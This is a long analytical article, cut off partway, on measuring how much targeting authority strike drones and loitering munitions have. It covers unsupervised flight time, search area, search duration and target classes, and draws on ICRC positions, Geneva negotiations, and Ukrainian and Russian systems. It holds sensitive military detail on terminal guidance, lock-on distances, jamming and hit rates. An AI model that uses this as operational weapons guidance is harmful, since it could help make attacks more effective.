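# Measuring machine authority in strike drones by unsupervised flight time, search area, search duration and target classes

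## What a strike drone can decide alone, and four ways to measure it

A strike drone is an uncrewed aircraft that attacks a target, usually by flying into it. Some are small quadcopters that a soldier steers by watching a video feed. Others, known as loitering munitions, can stay over an area before they attack. Armed forces have used loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. Fewer than ten countries made them in 2017, and nearly 24 did by mid-2022, according to Bode and Watts, academics who study autonomy in weapons.

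People plan and launch all of these attacks, but how much the software does after launch varies a great deal. Machine authority is the share of an attack's decisions that onboard software makes on its own. Manufacturers and journalists mostly describe it with labels such as "fully autonomous" or "human in the loop". Four quantities describe it more exactly: how many seconds the drone flies after a person can no longer stop it, how large an area it searches, how long it searches, and which classes of object it may attack.

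### An attack from launch to impact

In this hypothetical attack, which uses round numbers, a crew launches a winged loitering munition to hit a supply truck on a road 25 kilometres away.

The crew draws the route on a map before the flight. An autopilot flies the drone along it at 100 kilometres an hour and reaches the road after a quarter of an hour. Software holds the height and corrects for wind on the way, but it does not decide what the drone will hit.

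The crew has marked a box of 2 by 3 kilometres around the road. The drone circles over the box for up to ten minutes, filming the ground. A radio link carries the video to the operator and commands back to the drone. Many drones also carry recognition software, which is trained on labelled pictures and draws a frame around anything resembling a category it was trained to recognise, such as "truck" or "person". These categories are called object classes.

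Either the operator or the software then chooses a target from what the search finds. Most manufacturers describe a mode in which the operator looks at the picture and touches one object on the screen, such as a truck. The same drone may have another mode, in which the software takes the first object that matches a class the crew has allowed, and nobody looks at that object before the drone turns towards it.

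A drone begins its dive 1,500 metres from a truck. At 30 metres a second, the dive lasts 50 seconds. As the drone descends, hills and buildings come between it and the operator's antenna, and an enemy jammer near the road may also drown the radio signal in noise. In this example, the operator loses the picture 600 metres from the truck. Terminal guidance, which is onboard steering towards a target an operator has already chosen, keeps the truck in the middle of the frame and flies the last 20 seconds without the radio link.

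The operator needs the same link to call off the attack. If a bus pulls up beside the truck when the drone is 1,000 metres away, the operator can turn it aside. If the bus arrives when the drone is 500 metres away, the operator can no longer see it, and the drone will break off only if its software includes a rule for that.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). Under this definition, software that navigates or locks on to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The drone that attacks the truck is therefore autonomous if its software selects the truck, but not if the operator does so by touching the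 screen.

### The four quantities

Three versions of the attack are enough to distinguish the quantities. In the first, the operator picks the truck. In the second, the software picks it, and the operator watches and can stop the attack until the link fails during the dive. In the third, jamming cuts the link as the drone enters the box, and the software carries out the rest of the attack alone.

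| | Operator picks | Software picks, operator can stop it | Software picks, no link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupervised time | 20 s | 20 s | up to 650 s |
| Search area | 0 | 6 km² | 6 km² |
| Search duration | 0 | up to 600 s | up to 600 s |
| Object classes | none | truck | truck |

Unsupervised time is the time in seconds from the last moment a person could have stopped or redirected the attack until impact. It is easy to confuse with hands-off time, which runs from the last human command until impact. If the operator picks the truck by touching the screen, that touch is the last command and hands-off time is 50 seconds. If the software picks the truck, the last command is the one that started the search, so hands-off time can reach 650 seconds whether or not anyone is watching. Unlike hands-off time, unsupervised time depends on whether an operator could still have called the drone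 back.

Search area is the ground, in square kilometres, within which the drone may pick a target that no person has designated. If the operator picks the target, the search area is zero, even if the camera scans 6 square kilometres, because the software can only point out objects. Search duration is how long the drone may pick such a target, measured in seconds for a short search and hours for a long one.

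The fourth measure is the list of object classes the software may choose targets from on its own. The number of classes means little without their names, because "warship" and "person" each count as one class, but a drone that may attack people poses a very different danger from one that may attack only ships.

### Why the usual labels measure badly

"Human in the loop" typically means that an operator monitors the drone over a two-way link and must authorise the use of force. Bode and Watts found that most makers of loitering munitions describe their products this way. They also found that the models designed to attack people have an endurance of 15 minutes to six hours and a range of 5 to 50 kilometres. If range is treated as the radius of a circle, a drone could reach at most about 80 square kilometres at the shortest range and 7,900 at the longest. The search area is zero as long as a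 person designates each target. But if the link fails or the crew switches modes, only the drone's reach limits the search area, and the "human in the loop" label doesn't indicate how large that is.

The term "fully autonomous" has the opposite fault. Under the ICRC's (2021) simple test, a weapon is autonomous if no person chooses the specific target. This works well for sorting weapons into two groups, as a legal definition must, but it cannot rank the weapons within a group. Suppose one drone may hunt trucks for ten minutes in the box of 6 square kilometres, and another may do so for two hours over 400 square kilometres. Both are autonomous by this test, but the second has far more chances to come across a farmer's truck, because it searches a much larger area for twelve times as long. Numbered levels of autonomy add more categories but don't measure how far apart they are.

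### Capability, permission and use

Each of the four quantities can have three values for the same drone: capability, which is what the software and airframe can do; permission, which is what the rules or orders allow; and use, which is what happened in a given attack. Suppose the munition in the example has a 40-minute battery and could search for almost 25 minutes after flying to the road. The crew's orders allow ten minutes, and it finds a truck after three. All three figures correctly describe how long it searches, so a reader who sees one in a brochure or news report needs to know which it is.

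The dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, shows what happens when people confuse capability, permission and use. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the drone a year earlier to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that its missions are "fully performed by the operator". Bode and Watts point out that, before the panel's report, STM had advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertisement concerned capability, while the panel made a claim about use. STM's answer describes how operators are meant to fly the drone, which is closer to permission, and does not settle what happened in Libya.

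Many remote-controlled weapons can already identify, track or select targets, and the ICRC judged in 2021 that "a software upgrade or even just a change of doctrine" would let them apply force by themselves too. Its example was the remote-controlled gun that guards some borders and bases, which selects human targets by itself. To the ICRC's knowledge, a person still had to authorise each use of force. The head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade munitions, has said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

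There is less evidence about use. In 2023, armies did not appear to be using loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, according to Bode and Watts. By November 2026, activists at the United Nations talks in Geneva said that drones able to strike on their own had been used in a few conflicts but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

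### Time, area and target type as legal limits

The US Department of Defense has addressed some of these quantities since November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive required designers to ensure that a weapon would complete its engagement within the time its commander and operator intended, and otherwise break off or ask for further human input. The January 2023 revision added geographic area to this requirement. The 2012 directive addressed target type indirectly, by waiving a special senior review for supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attack, provided they do not select people as targets. The directive set no limit in minutes or kilometres, so a commander who intends a long search over a wide area can comply with it.

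In May 2021, the ICRC asked states to adopt binding rules that limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of use. It said that most autonomous weapons then operated autonomously only for short periods, that many were fixed in place, and that their targets were mainly objects such as incoming missiles, aircraft, ships, radars and tanks. The ICRC expected that, without agreed limits, such weapons would cover wider areas for longer periods and attack a greater variety of objects. Measurements of search area, search duration and target classes can test this forecast.

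The ICRC later explained in full why these quantities matter. The laws of war require a person to judge whether an attack is lawful, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger the strike, or when, or where. They must therefore judge in advance every strike that could happen across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. Every added square kilometre, hour or object class adds possible strikes to foresee, and beyond some point no commander can foresee them all.

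The target type matters because a judgement that a target is lawful becomes outdated faster for some types than for others. A tank or a military radar, which the ICRC calls a military objective by nature, will almost certainly still be a lawful target an hour after launch. A civilian vehicle that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they use it, and a weapon set to hit utility trucks carrying troops could as easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders can stop being a lawful target within seconds.

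In the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can assess it. By that definition, the truck attack with a watching operator legally lasts up to 650 seconds, although its unsupervised time is only 20 seconds. The crew has to foresee what could happen during the longer period and can no longer correct a mistake during the shorter one, and a drone can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

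In 2023, the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concluded that states should limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Bode and Watts, who studied existing weapons, argued the same year that long endurance and range separate a person's judgement from the use of force in space and time. In the policy report behind their article, they recommended controls on duration and geographical area.

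### The Geneva text

The experts then spent three years on a draft. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has the clearest wording. Under it, states should keep a weapon's effects foreseeable and controllable, including by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The text adds the number of engagements to the ICRC's themes of time, space and target. A drone that destroys itself on impact can engage only once, so this number distinguishes such drones only when they fly in groups. Another clause would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

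The draft of July 2026 no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiation but objected to this change. It asked the group to restore the restriction and to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic UN transcript of that day, the chair told delegates that the group had considered wording about a system's purpose or primary function but not adopted it, and that what matters is what the system can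 do. On that reading, the definition covers a drone with a latent autonomous mode even when an operator flies it by hand. The Geneva approach therefore defines the weapon by what it can do, and uses limits such as duration and geographical scope to restrict how people use it.

The chair also distinguished a specific group that people have determined, such as an enemy formation identified by planners, from a class of targets within which the system itself finds the objects to attack. Specifying only a class does not take a weapon out of the characterization. This distinction helps define search area. People have designated the target if a drone is sent against one identified column of trucks, but not if it is sent to find trucks. The difference is smaller if the column left an hour ago and the drone has to search for it.

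The phrase "operating together" creates another difficulty. The post in EJIL: Talk! describes networks in which one sensor finds a possible target, a program analyzes the data and a separate weapon attacks, and these roles change with the situation. The search area of such a network is all the ground its sensors cover, so a figure for the strike drone alone would be far too low.

None of this is legally binding yet. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that France reminded the other participants during the September session that the text is not a treaty. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

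The convention's Review Conference followed in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed to start negotiating rules, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, ABC News reported. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 countries can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

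The December 2025 draft and the ICRC's 2021 recommendations both name duration, area and target type but give no figures for them. Unsupervised time does not appear as a quantity; the nearest provision in the draft is that people should be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner". There is a case for omitting figures, since ten minutes over open sea and ten minutes over a town carry different risks, but the same convention has set numerical limits on a weapon before. Its 1996 protocol on mines, which the ICRC regards as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, requires that at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in a thousand still work after 120 days.

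## How many seconds the drone flies beyond human intervention

Unsupervised time, which the Geneva draft leaves out, is the easiest of the four quantities to estimate. Most drones fly unsupervised mainly in the final stretch, under terminal guidance, so the time depends on the length of that stretch and the drone's speed.

### How terminal guidance works

Most of the published figures come from Ukraine, where both armies rely on FPV (first-person-view) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers by video. The pilot flies towards the target area until a target, such as a truck, appears on the screen, and then marks it. The software stores the part of the image inside the mark. In each new frame, it searches near the mark's last position for the best match and moves the mark there. At 30 frames a second and 100 km/h, the drone travels less than a metre between frames, so the truck barely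 shifts in the image. The autopilot turns the drone to keep the mark in the centre, and if it succeeds, the drone hits the truck. The camera and computer are on board, so tracking and steering don't need the radio.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews, describes two such systems. The TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is a camera and a small computer board that together cost about $50 to $100. In a demonstration, the pilot flipped one switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck, and the software took over. One algorithm tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline.

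Drone makers told CSIS that the other system, the VGI-9, is among the most widely used. Its pilot enters a PIN before the mission, flies to the area, looks for a target in an enlarged part of the picture, and locks on. The drone then begins its final descent without further input. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone with the right stick, for example towards a tank's thinner armour.

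A drone can follow a target without recognising what it is. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that memorise an image of a target and follow it when it moves, but cannot tell targets apart without a person. If the pilot marks an ambulance instead of a truck, such a drone will follow the ambulance. Software can also track an object while a person steers. Videos from operators of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, show a moving box and the words "target locked", but Breaking Defense noted that the box may only have highlighted the target for the operator.

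### Hands-off time and unsupervised time

If the pilot sends no command after lock-on, hands-off time starts there. Unsupervised time may start at the same moment, or later, or never.

A test of the Hero 400EC loitering munition shows how much hands-off time and unsupervised time can differ. According to TWZ's *Flying a suicide drone from the back of a Marine Corps UH-1*, an operator had the drone lock onto floating hulks and metal containers, begin its terminal attack, and then abort before impact. If a similar attack took 30 seconds from lock-on to impact and the operator let it finish, hands-off time would be 30 seconds, but unsupervised time would be zero because the operator could have aborted at any point.

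Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, found that makers of loitering munitions generally advertise an "abort/wave-off" function. They also warned that little can be learned from open sources about the quality of the operator's control. An abort function can reduce the unsupervised time to zero, but whether it does so in a given attack depends on the link between the operator and the drone.

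Even with a good link, a drone realistically flies at least a few seconds beyond human intervention. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds for FPV pilots. A drone at 100 km/h covers 56 to 83 metres in that time, so an abort command sent just before impact would arrive too late. The pilot also needs time to notice a problem, such as a bus beside the target truck, and react.

The VGI-9's small corrections are harder to classify. Each correction is a human command, so it restarts the count of hands-off time. But moving the aim point from a tank's turret to its engine does not stop the attack, and CSIS mentions no abort command for this system. If the pilot cannot steer the drone far enough to miss, unsupervised time begins at lock-on, even if the pilot is still making corrections. TAF Drones, another Ukrainian manufacturer, advertises a module that can abort in flight. If both systems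 locked on at the same distance, flew at the same speed and received no corrections, their hands-off times would be equal, but their unsupervised times would be quite different.

### Distance divided by speed

The basic estimate is

t = d / v

where d is the distance left to fly and v is the speed at which the drone closes that distance. Dividing a speed in km/h by 3.6 converts it to metres per second, so 100 km/h is about 28 metres per second. At that speed, 150 metres takes about 5 seconds, 500 metres about 18 and 1,000 metres about 36.

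Setting d to the distance at lock-on gives hands-off time, and setting it to the distance at which the link fails gives unsupervised time. Manufacturers usually publish the lock-on distance, so a calculation from a brochure gives hands-off time. Unsupervised time can't be longer than this if the link survives until lock-on.

The jammer's range determines how much shorter the unsupervised time is than the hands-off time. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on at 1,000 metres and loses its link at 300 metres flies hands-off for 36 seconds and unsupervised for the last 11. Against a stronger jammer that reaches 1,000 metres, both times are 36 seconds.

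A moving target changes the closing speed. If a truck drives at 80 km/h straight towards a drone flying at 100, they close at 180 km/h. If the drone chases the truck from behind, they close at only 20. For a truck that starts out crossing the drone's path at a right angle, the time depends on how the drone steers. One that always points straight at the truck needs

t = d × v / (v² − u²)

where u is the truck's speed. One that steers for the point where the truck will be needs only d / √(v² − u²). CSIS lists predicting a target's movements among the improvements it expects in future systems, so the table uses the slower method.

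| Lock-on distance | Parked truck | Truck approaching at 80 km/h | Truck crossing at 80 km/h | Truck driving away at 80 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 m | 5 s | 3 s | 15 s | 27 s |
| 500 m | 18 s | 10 s | 50 s | 90 s |
| 1,000 m | 36 s | 20 s | 100 s | 180 s |

*Drone speed 100 km/h. All times run from lock-on to impact.*

The last column matters as well as the lock-on distance, because the truck drives 4 kilometres in 180 seconds. The pilot may have marked it on an empty road, and the drone may reach it in a village. Although nobody chose the location of the strike, the search area is still zero because a person chose the truck.

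A curved approach lengthens the flight. If the drone flies a quarter of a circle from the lock-on point to the target, the path is 11 percent longer than the straight line, and 18 seconds becomes 20. A half circle adds 57 percent, for a total of 28 seconds. Brochures also tend to give top speed, and a drone flies slower with a heavy warhead or into a headwind, so the published figures give a minimum time.

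The link may also fail before the pilot has locked on, which can end the attack if the drone has only a simple tracker. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* makes this point about a drone whose intercepted video shows several signal losses before lock-on. In this situation, the VGI-9's cruise mode holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone. If the picture then returns and the pilot picks a target, the seconds in cruise mode do not count, because a person could intervene again afterwards.

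The seconds before lock-on count as hands-off time if the software can lock on by itself. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says he can set an approximate waypoint several kilometres away, and the drone homes in once its camera captures the target. If the last command is a waypoint 3 kilometres ahead, close to the target, hands-off time at 100 km/h is about 108 seconds, even if the software locks on only for the final 500 metres. If the link has failed by lock-on and nobody has designated the target, the software selects it, and the search area is no longer zero.

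### Published lock-on distances

Savage's *Ukraine conflict* (June 2024) quotes one of the earlier official figures, from Oleksandr Bornyakov, a Ukrainian deputy minister. He said that the operator typically selects the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range in which Russian tactical jammers tend to operate. This suggests that the distance depends on the jammers' range, because the pilot has to lock on before the drone flies into the interference.

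A year later, TAF Drones gave more precise figures for its Last Mile module. Khomenko and Frolova reported distances of 500 metres for stationary targets and 150 metres for moving ones in *Ukraine to Mass-Produce “Last Mile” Smart Drone System*. At the module's highest advertised speed, 120 km/h, a drone would cover those distances in 15 and 4.5 seconds, ignoring the target's own movement.

In July 2025, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reported that the TFL-1 module's onboard computer took over for the last 500 metres. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that a soldier involved in trials said the module could track a moving target from 400 metres. According to DroneXL, by July 2026 the module was part of the Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone whose operator can designate a target, including a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, from up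 to 1,000 metres.

| Date | System | Lock-on distance | Drone speed | Hands-off time, stationary target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | Ukrainian strike drones (Bornyakov) | 500–1,000 m | 100 km/h | 18–36 s |
| June 2025 | TAF Last Mile | 500 m | 100 km/h | 18 s |
| July 2025 | TFL-1 | 500 m | 100 km/h | 18 s |
| July 2026 | TFL-1 on Kolibri 10 Advance | 1,000 m | 100 km/h | 36 s |

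*The speed of 100 km/h is an assumption that makes the systems comparable.*

The TFL-1's distance doubled in a year, but that doesn't establish a general trend, since Bornyakov had already given 1,000 metres as the upper figure in 2024. In September 2026, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* described a test that required lock-on from at least 500 metres. By contrast, the ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year.

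CSIS found that recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The combat average is half the best-case range, which is a reason to treat a maker's maximum with caution. Another module in the study, ZIR, locks on from 1 kilometre but "operates autonomously up to 3 km away". The drone would cover those distances in 36 and 108 seconds, but CSIS does not explain what it does between 3 kilometres and lock-on. If it flies towards a point on the map without further commands, 108 seconds is the better estimate of its time without human intervention.

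The Litavr, a Ukrainian interceptor that attacks other drones in the air, locks on from up to 2 kilometres away and has a top speed of 300 km/h, according to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026). At top speed, it would take 24 seconds to reach a hovering target from 2 kilometres, or 60 seconds if the target were flying away at 180 km/h. The pilot keeps control of thrust and detonation after handing over the steering, so unsupervised time can be close to zero while the link works.

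Dividing the lock-on distance by top speed also ignores any slowing down after lock-on. LB.ua's *F-Drones unveils what it says is world's first fully autonomous quadcopter interceptor* (2026) reports the manufacturer's claim that a more automated version of the Litavr takes off, approaches and locks on by itself, then slows down several hundred metres from the target and keeps tracking it.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

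Armies accept the loss of control because pilots often miss without automated guidance. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that the success rate is only 10 to 15 percent for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones, and 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. A Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 put the rate at 30 to 50 percent for most units and as low as 10 percent for new pilots, and said jamming was the main problem.

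CSIS puts the hit rate with guidance at around 70 to 80 percent, up from 10 to 20 percent. The average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, so guidance would cut that number from between five and ten to fewer than two. This roughly agrees with CSIS's statement that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine.

How much guidance helps depends heavily on the skill of the pilot it replaces. Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent is a fivefold gain, but for a skilled pilot who already hits 40 percent of the time, reaching 75 percent would less than double the rate. The Fourth Law claims two to four times as many hits, which falls between these cases. In March 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of an article by the technology journalist David Hambling, reported that developers claimed hit rates of 80 percent, while frontline commanders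 described mixed results.

Tests provide limited support. All of the first ten TFL-1 launches in one trial hit their targets, according to RBC-Ukraine. A system with a true hit rate of 80 percent would hit ten out of ten about one time in nine, so this result does not show that the rate is close to 100 percent.

The ministry's test in September was more demanding because every manufacturer faced the same task. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven manufacturers passed. A drone that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, and one that hits 80 percent of the time would pass nine times out of ten. Six passes out of seven therefore fit the claimed 70 to 80 percent well, but cannot confirm it for any one manufacturer.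 The ministry's account does not mention jamming, the main reason to use guidance.

All these rates measure whether the drone reached the object the pilot marked, so a drone that hits a truck the pilot mistook for a military one still counts as a success.

### Where the measure breaks down

A faster drone covers the same distance in fewer seconds, so it gets a lower score without being under better control. The Geran-4 Seeker is a Russian jet-powered strike drone that can keep homing after it loses its link. In September 2026 the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that in good weather it can lock onto a locomotive or a single building from about 5 to 6 kilometres, and onto a ship or a large warehouse from up to 10, according to 24 Канал's *Новий "Шахед Сікер" розпізнає цілі за кілометри* (2026). At its top speed of 500 km/h, it covers 5 kilometres in 36 seconds. The Kolibri,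 at 100 km/h, takes 36 seconds to fly 1 kilometre. The two drones get the same score, although the Geran-4 flies five times as far without needing a person.

Counting seconds still has some value, because a bus has less time to drive up to the target during a short dive than during a long one. But higher speed also shortens the time in which a person can supervise the attack. If a drone locks on at 1,000 metres and loses its link at 300, the operator has 25 seconds to call it off at 100 km/h and fewer than 13 at 200 km/h. Doubling the speed cuts unsupervised time from 11 seconds to about 5, but it also halves the time the operator has to notice a mistake. Giving the distance as well as the time makes this effect visible.

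The score also depends on enemy jammers and terrain. The same drone with the same software may fly unsupervised for almost zero seconds over an open field and for 36 seconds beside a strong jammer. A brochure figure therefore describes the drone's capability, and the value for a particular attack can be determined only from the point at which the link failed.

If a drone has no radio, its unsupervised time starts at launch. In the supply truck example, the drone took 900 seconds to fly to the road, up to 600 to search and 50 to dive. Without a radio, it would have been unsupervised for up to 1,550 seconds. That total includes the whole search, so adding search duration to it would count the search twice. The same would apply to the drone described in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), if it carried no radio.

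A large part of those 1,550 seconds may involve no choice of target. A drone without a radio that flies for 900 seconds to fixed coordinates and dives for 50 has an unsupervised time of 950 seconds, but its software never selects a target. An FPV drone that is out of contact for its last 20 seconds and picks a person by itself in that time has an unsupervised time of only 20 seconds, although its software makes the more serious decision.

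Long flights on autopilot can make a drone seem less supervised than it is. According to CSIS, the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, can fly parts of its route by itself, but an operator steers most of the final approach, which can be more than 1,250 kilometres from the launch point. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the operator keeps contact over that distance. If the link holds to the end, the hours on autopilot do not count as unsupervised time, because a person could still have turned the drone away just before impact.

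## How large an area the drone searches, and for how long

Search area and search duration distinguish a drone that searches for trucks from one that flies to fixed coordinates, for which both are zero. Search duration can be calculated from the battery, the speed and the distance to the target area. Search area is harder to determine, because a reported "area" can mean several things.

### Drawn area, reachable area and camera strip

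In the supply truck example, the crew drew a box of 6 square kilometres on the map. This drawn area is what the crew permits the drone to search. The reachable area, which is all the ground the drone could get to on its remaining battery or fuel, measures its capability. The strip that passes through the camera's view during the flight measures its actual use.

These areas can differ enormously in size. At the road, the drone in the example has enough battery left to fly another 40 kilometres in any direction at 100 km/h. If its camera captures a strip 500 metres wide, ten minutes of circling at that speed covers 8.3 square kilometres, counting ground each time the camera passes over it.

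| Area | What determines it | Supply truck example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn | The crew's box | 6 km² |
| Reachable | Battery left on arrival | about 5,000 km² |
| Camera strip | Speed, width of view and time | up to 8.3 km², with overlaps |

The drawn area is the search area only if something stops the drone from attacking outside it. Software can do this by checking the drone's position many times a minute and turning it back when it reaches the edge. Without such a rule, the drawn area is only an instruction to the crew, and if the link fails, the search area can grow more than 800-fold, to everywhere the drone can reach.

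The rule works only as well as the drone's navigation. Jamming often makes satellite positions unreliable, so some drones navigate by sight. The Hornet, an American strike drone that Ukraine uses, has a downward-facing camera and a processor that compares the terrain with a stored map, according to Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets*. If a drone's estimate of its position is wrong by up to 500 metres, the drone could attack targets up to 500 metres outside the box, which increases the 6 square kilometres to nearly 12. The same error adds only 15 percent to the area of a box of 10 by 20 kilometres.

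A drone inside the box can also see a truck outside it, so the software has to estimate the truck's position as well as its own. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an account by a software company of a system it tested in Sweden, explains how to do this with one ordinary camera. The software knows roughly how large each class of object is, and the smaller the object looks, the farther away it must be:

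distance = f × H / h

where H is the object's real height, h is its height in the image in pixels, and f is a constant that depends on the lens. With f at 1,000, a truck 3 metres high that takes up 10 pixels is 300 metres away. Single images gave errors of 0.5 to 5 percent in Scaleout's field tests, and averaging over many images brought the estimate to within 1 or 2 metres of the true position.

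This method depends on recognising the object correctly. If the 10 pixels belong to a van 2 metres high, the van is 200 metres away, but the software places it 100 metres too far away. Averaging doesn't remove this error, because it is the same in every image. Near the edge of the box, a drone that mistakes a van for a truck may also be wrong about whether it is allowed to attack there.

### Boxes, circles, corridors and roads

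Crews can draw the area in several shapes, and each shape has its own way of hiding how large the area is.

| Shape | What the crew sets | Area | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | Two sides, a and b | a × b | 10 by 20 km: 200 km² |
| Circle | Centre and radius r | πr² | radius 5 km: 79 km² |
| Corridor | Length L and width b | L × b | 20 by 2 km: 40 km² |
| Stretch of road | Start and end, L apart | L × width allowed beside the road | 20 km, 250 m on each side: 10 km² |

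A circular search zone suits a target last seen at a known point. Its area grows with the square of the radius, so doubling the radius in an order from 5 to 10 kilometres quadruples the ground to be searched. A corridor suits a search along a river or supply route, and its area only doubles when its length does.

The search area for a stretch of road depends on how far from the road the drone may attack. An order to hunt "on the road" doesn't make clear whether the drone may attack a vehicle at a petrol station 100 metres away, or a truck that has turned into a farmyard. If nobody has set this distance, the best substitute is the width of ground in which the camera can recognise a vehicle, because the software can only choose targets it recognises.

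### Desert, city and highway

Two search areas of equal size can contain very different numbers of people. A search area of 6 square kilometres contains about 6 people in a desert with one inhabitant per square kilometre, and about 24,000 in a city with 4,000 per square kilometre.

Roads create the same problem within a single landscape. Suppose 300 vehicles an hour use a highway and drive at 60 km/h. Dividing 300 by 60 gives 5 vehicles per kilometre, so a 20-kilometre stretch holds 100 vehicles at any moment. A search area that follows this stretch and extends 250 metres to each side covers 10 square kilometres. A box of 10 by 20 kilometres around the same stretch, with no other traffic in it, is 20 times as large. Measured by area, a drone searching the box has far more authority than one searching the strip, although both could choose from the same 100 vehicles.

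Dividing the number of vehicles or people by the area gives a density, which makes areas in different places comparable. The number of possible targets depends on both area and duration. The drone can at first choose among the 100 vehicles on the stretch, but another 300 drive onto it during an hour of searching, which brings the total to 400. On a busy road, an extra hour can therefore add more possible targets than extra kilometres would. In an empty desert, where nothing arrives, an extra hour only gives the drone more time to find what was already there.

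Density is much harder to know than area, however. Census figures record where people live rather than where they are at noon, and they are badly wrong after an evacuation. Traffic counts from before a war are of little use for a road that an army has closed to civilians. Few people can check a claim that an area of 200 square kilometres contained 100 vehicles, though anyone with a map can check its size. It makes sense to give the area first, then the density with its date and source, rather than merge them into one number.

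### Endurance minus transit

Search duration is the time the drone can stay in the air minus the time it needs to get to the area:

T = E − D / v

where E is endurance, D is the distance to the area and v is speed. The dive takes a little more off, and a drone that must fly home if it finds nothing has to save battery for the return. Most strike drones are expendable, so they can spend everything on the search.

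Endurance figures in brochures and articles include the flight to the target area. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* defines a munition's loiter as the whole time between launch and detonation. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and has one hour of endurance can search a target area 90 kilometres away for six minutes.

A Brookings article compares two weapons that attack air-defence radars. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on a radar's signal, detonates about 4.5 minutes after launch and has a range of about 55 miles (89 kilometres). The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles (about 480 kilometres). The article, which draws on the defence analyst Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, classes the Harpy as fully autonomous and the HARM as semi-autonomous, because a person directs the HARM and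 it then has little time to find a target.

The Harpy flies 33 times as long as the HARM but only about five and a half times as far, because the HARM is six times faster. Flying farther lets a weapon examine more ground, while flying longer allows more to change on the ground before it strikes.

The Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, gives an endurance of nine hours. The gap between this and the Brookings figure probably reflects different versions, so an endurance figure for "the Harpy" needs a version and a date. The Brookings figures imply a speed of about 190 km/h and suit the original 1990s Harpy. The company presented the newer Harpy NG in 2016, based on the airframe of its longer-flying Harop, and the nine hours most likely describe that version. Brookings lists up to six hours for the Harop, so even figures for closely related aircraft differ by half.

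Both versions take the same time to reach the search area, so their search durations differ by a larger ratio than their endurance. Against radars 200 kilometres away, either version would spend about an hour in transit at 190 km/h, leaving the older one about an hour and a half to search and the newer one about eight hours. The newer version has 3.6 times the endurance and would have more than five times the search duration.

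### How much of the area the drone sees

A drone with permission to search 200 square kilometres may see only a small part of them. The swept area is the ground its camera passes over:

S = v × w × T

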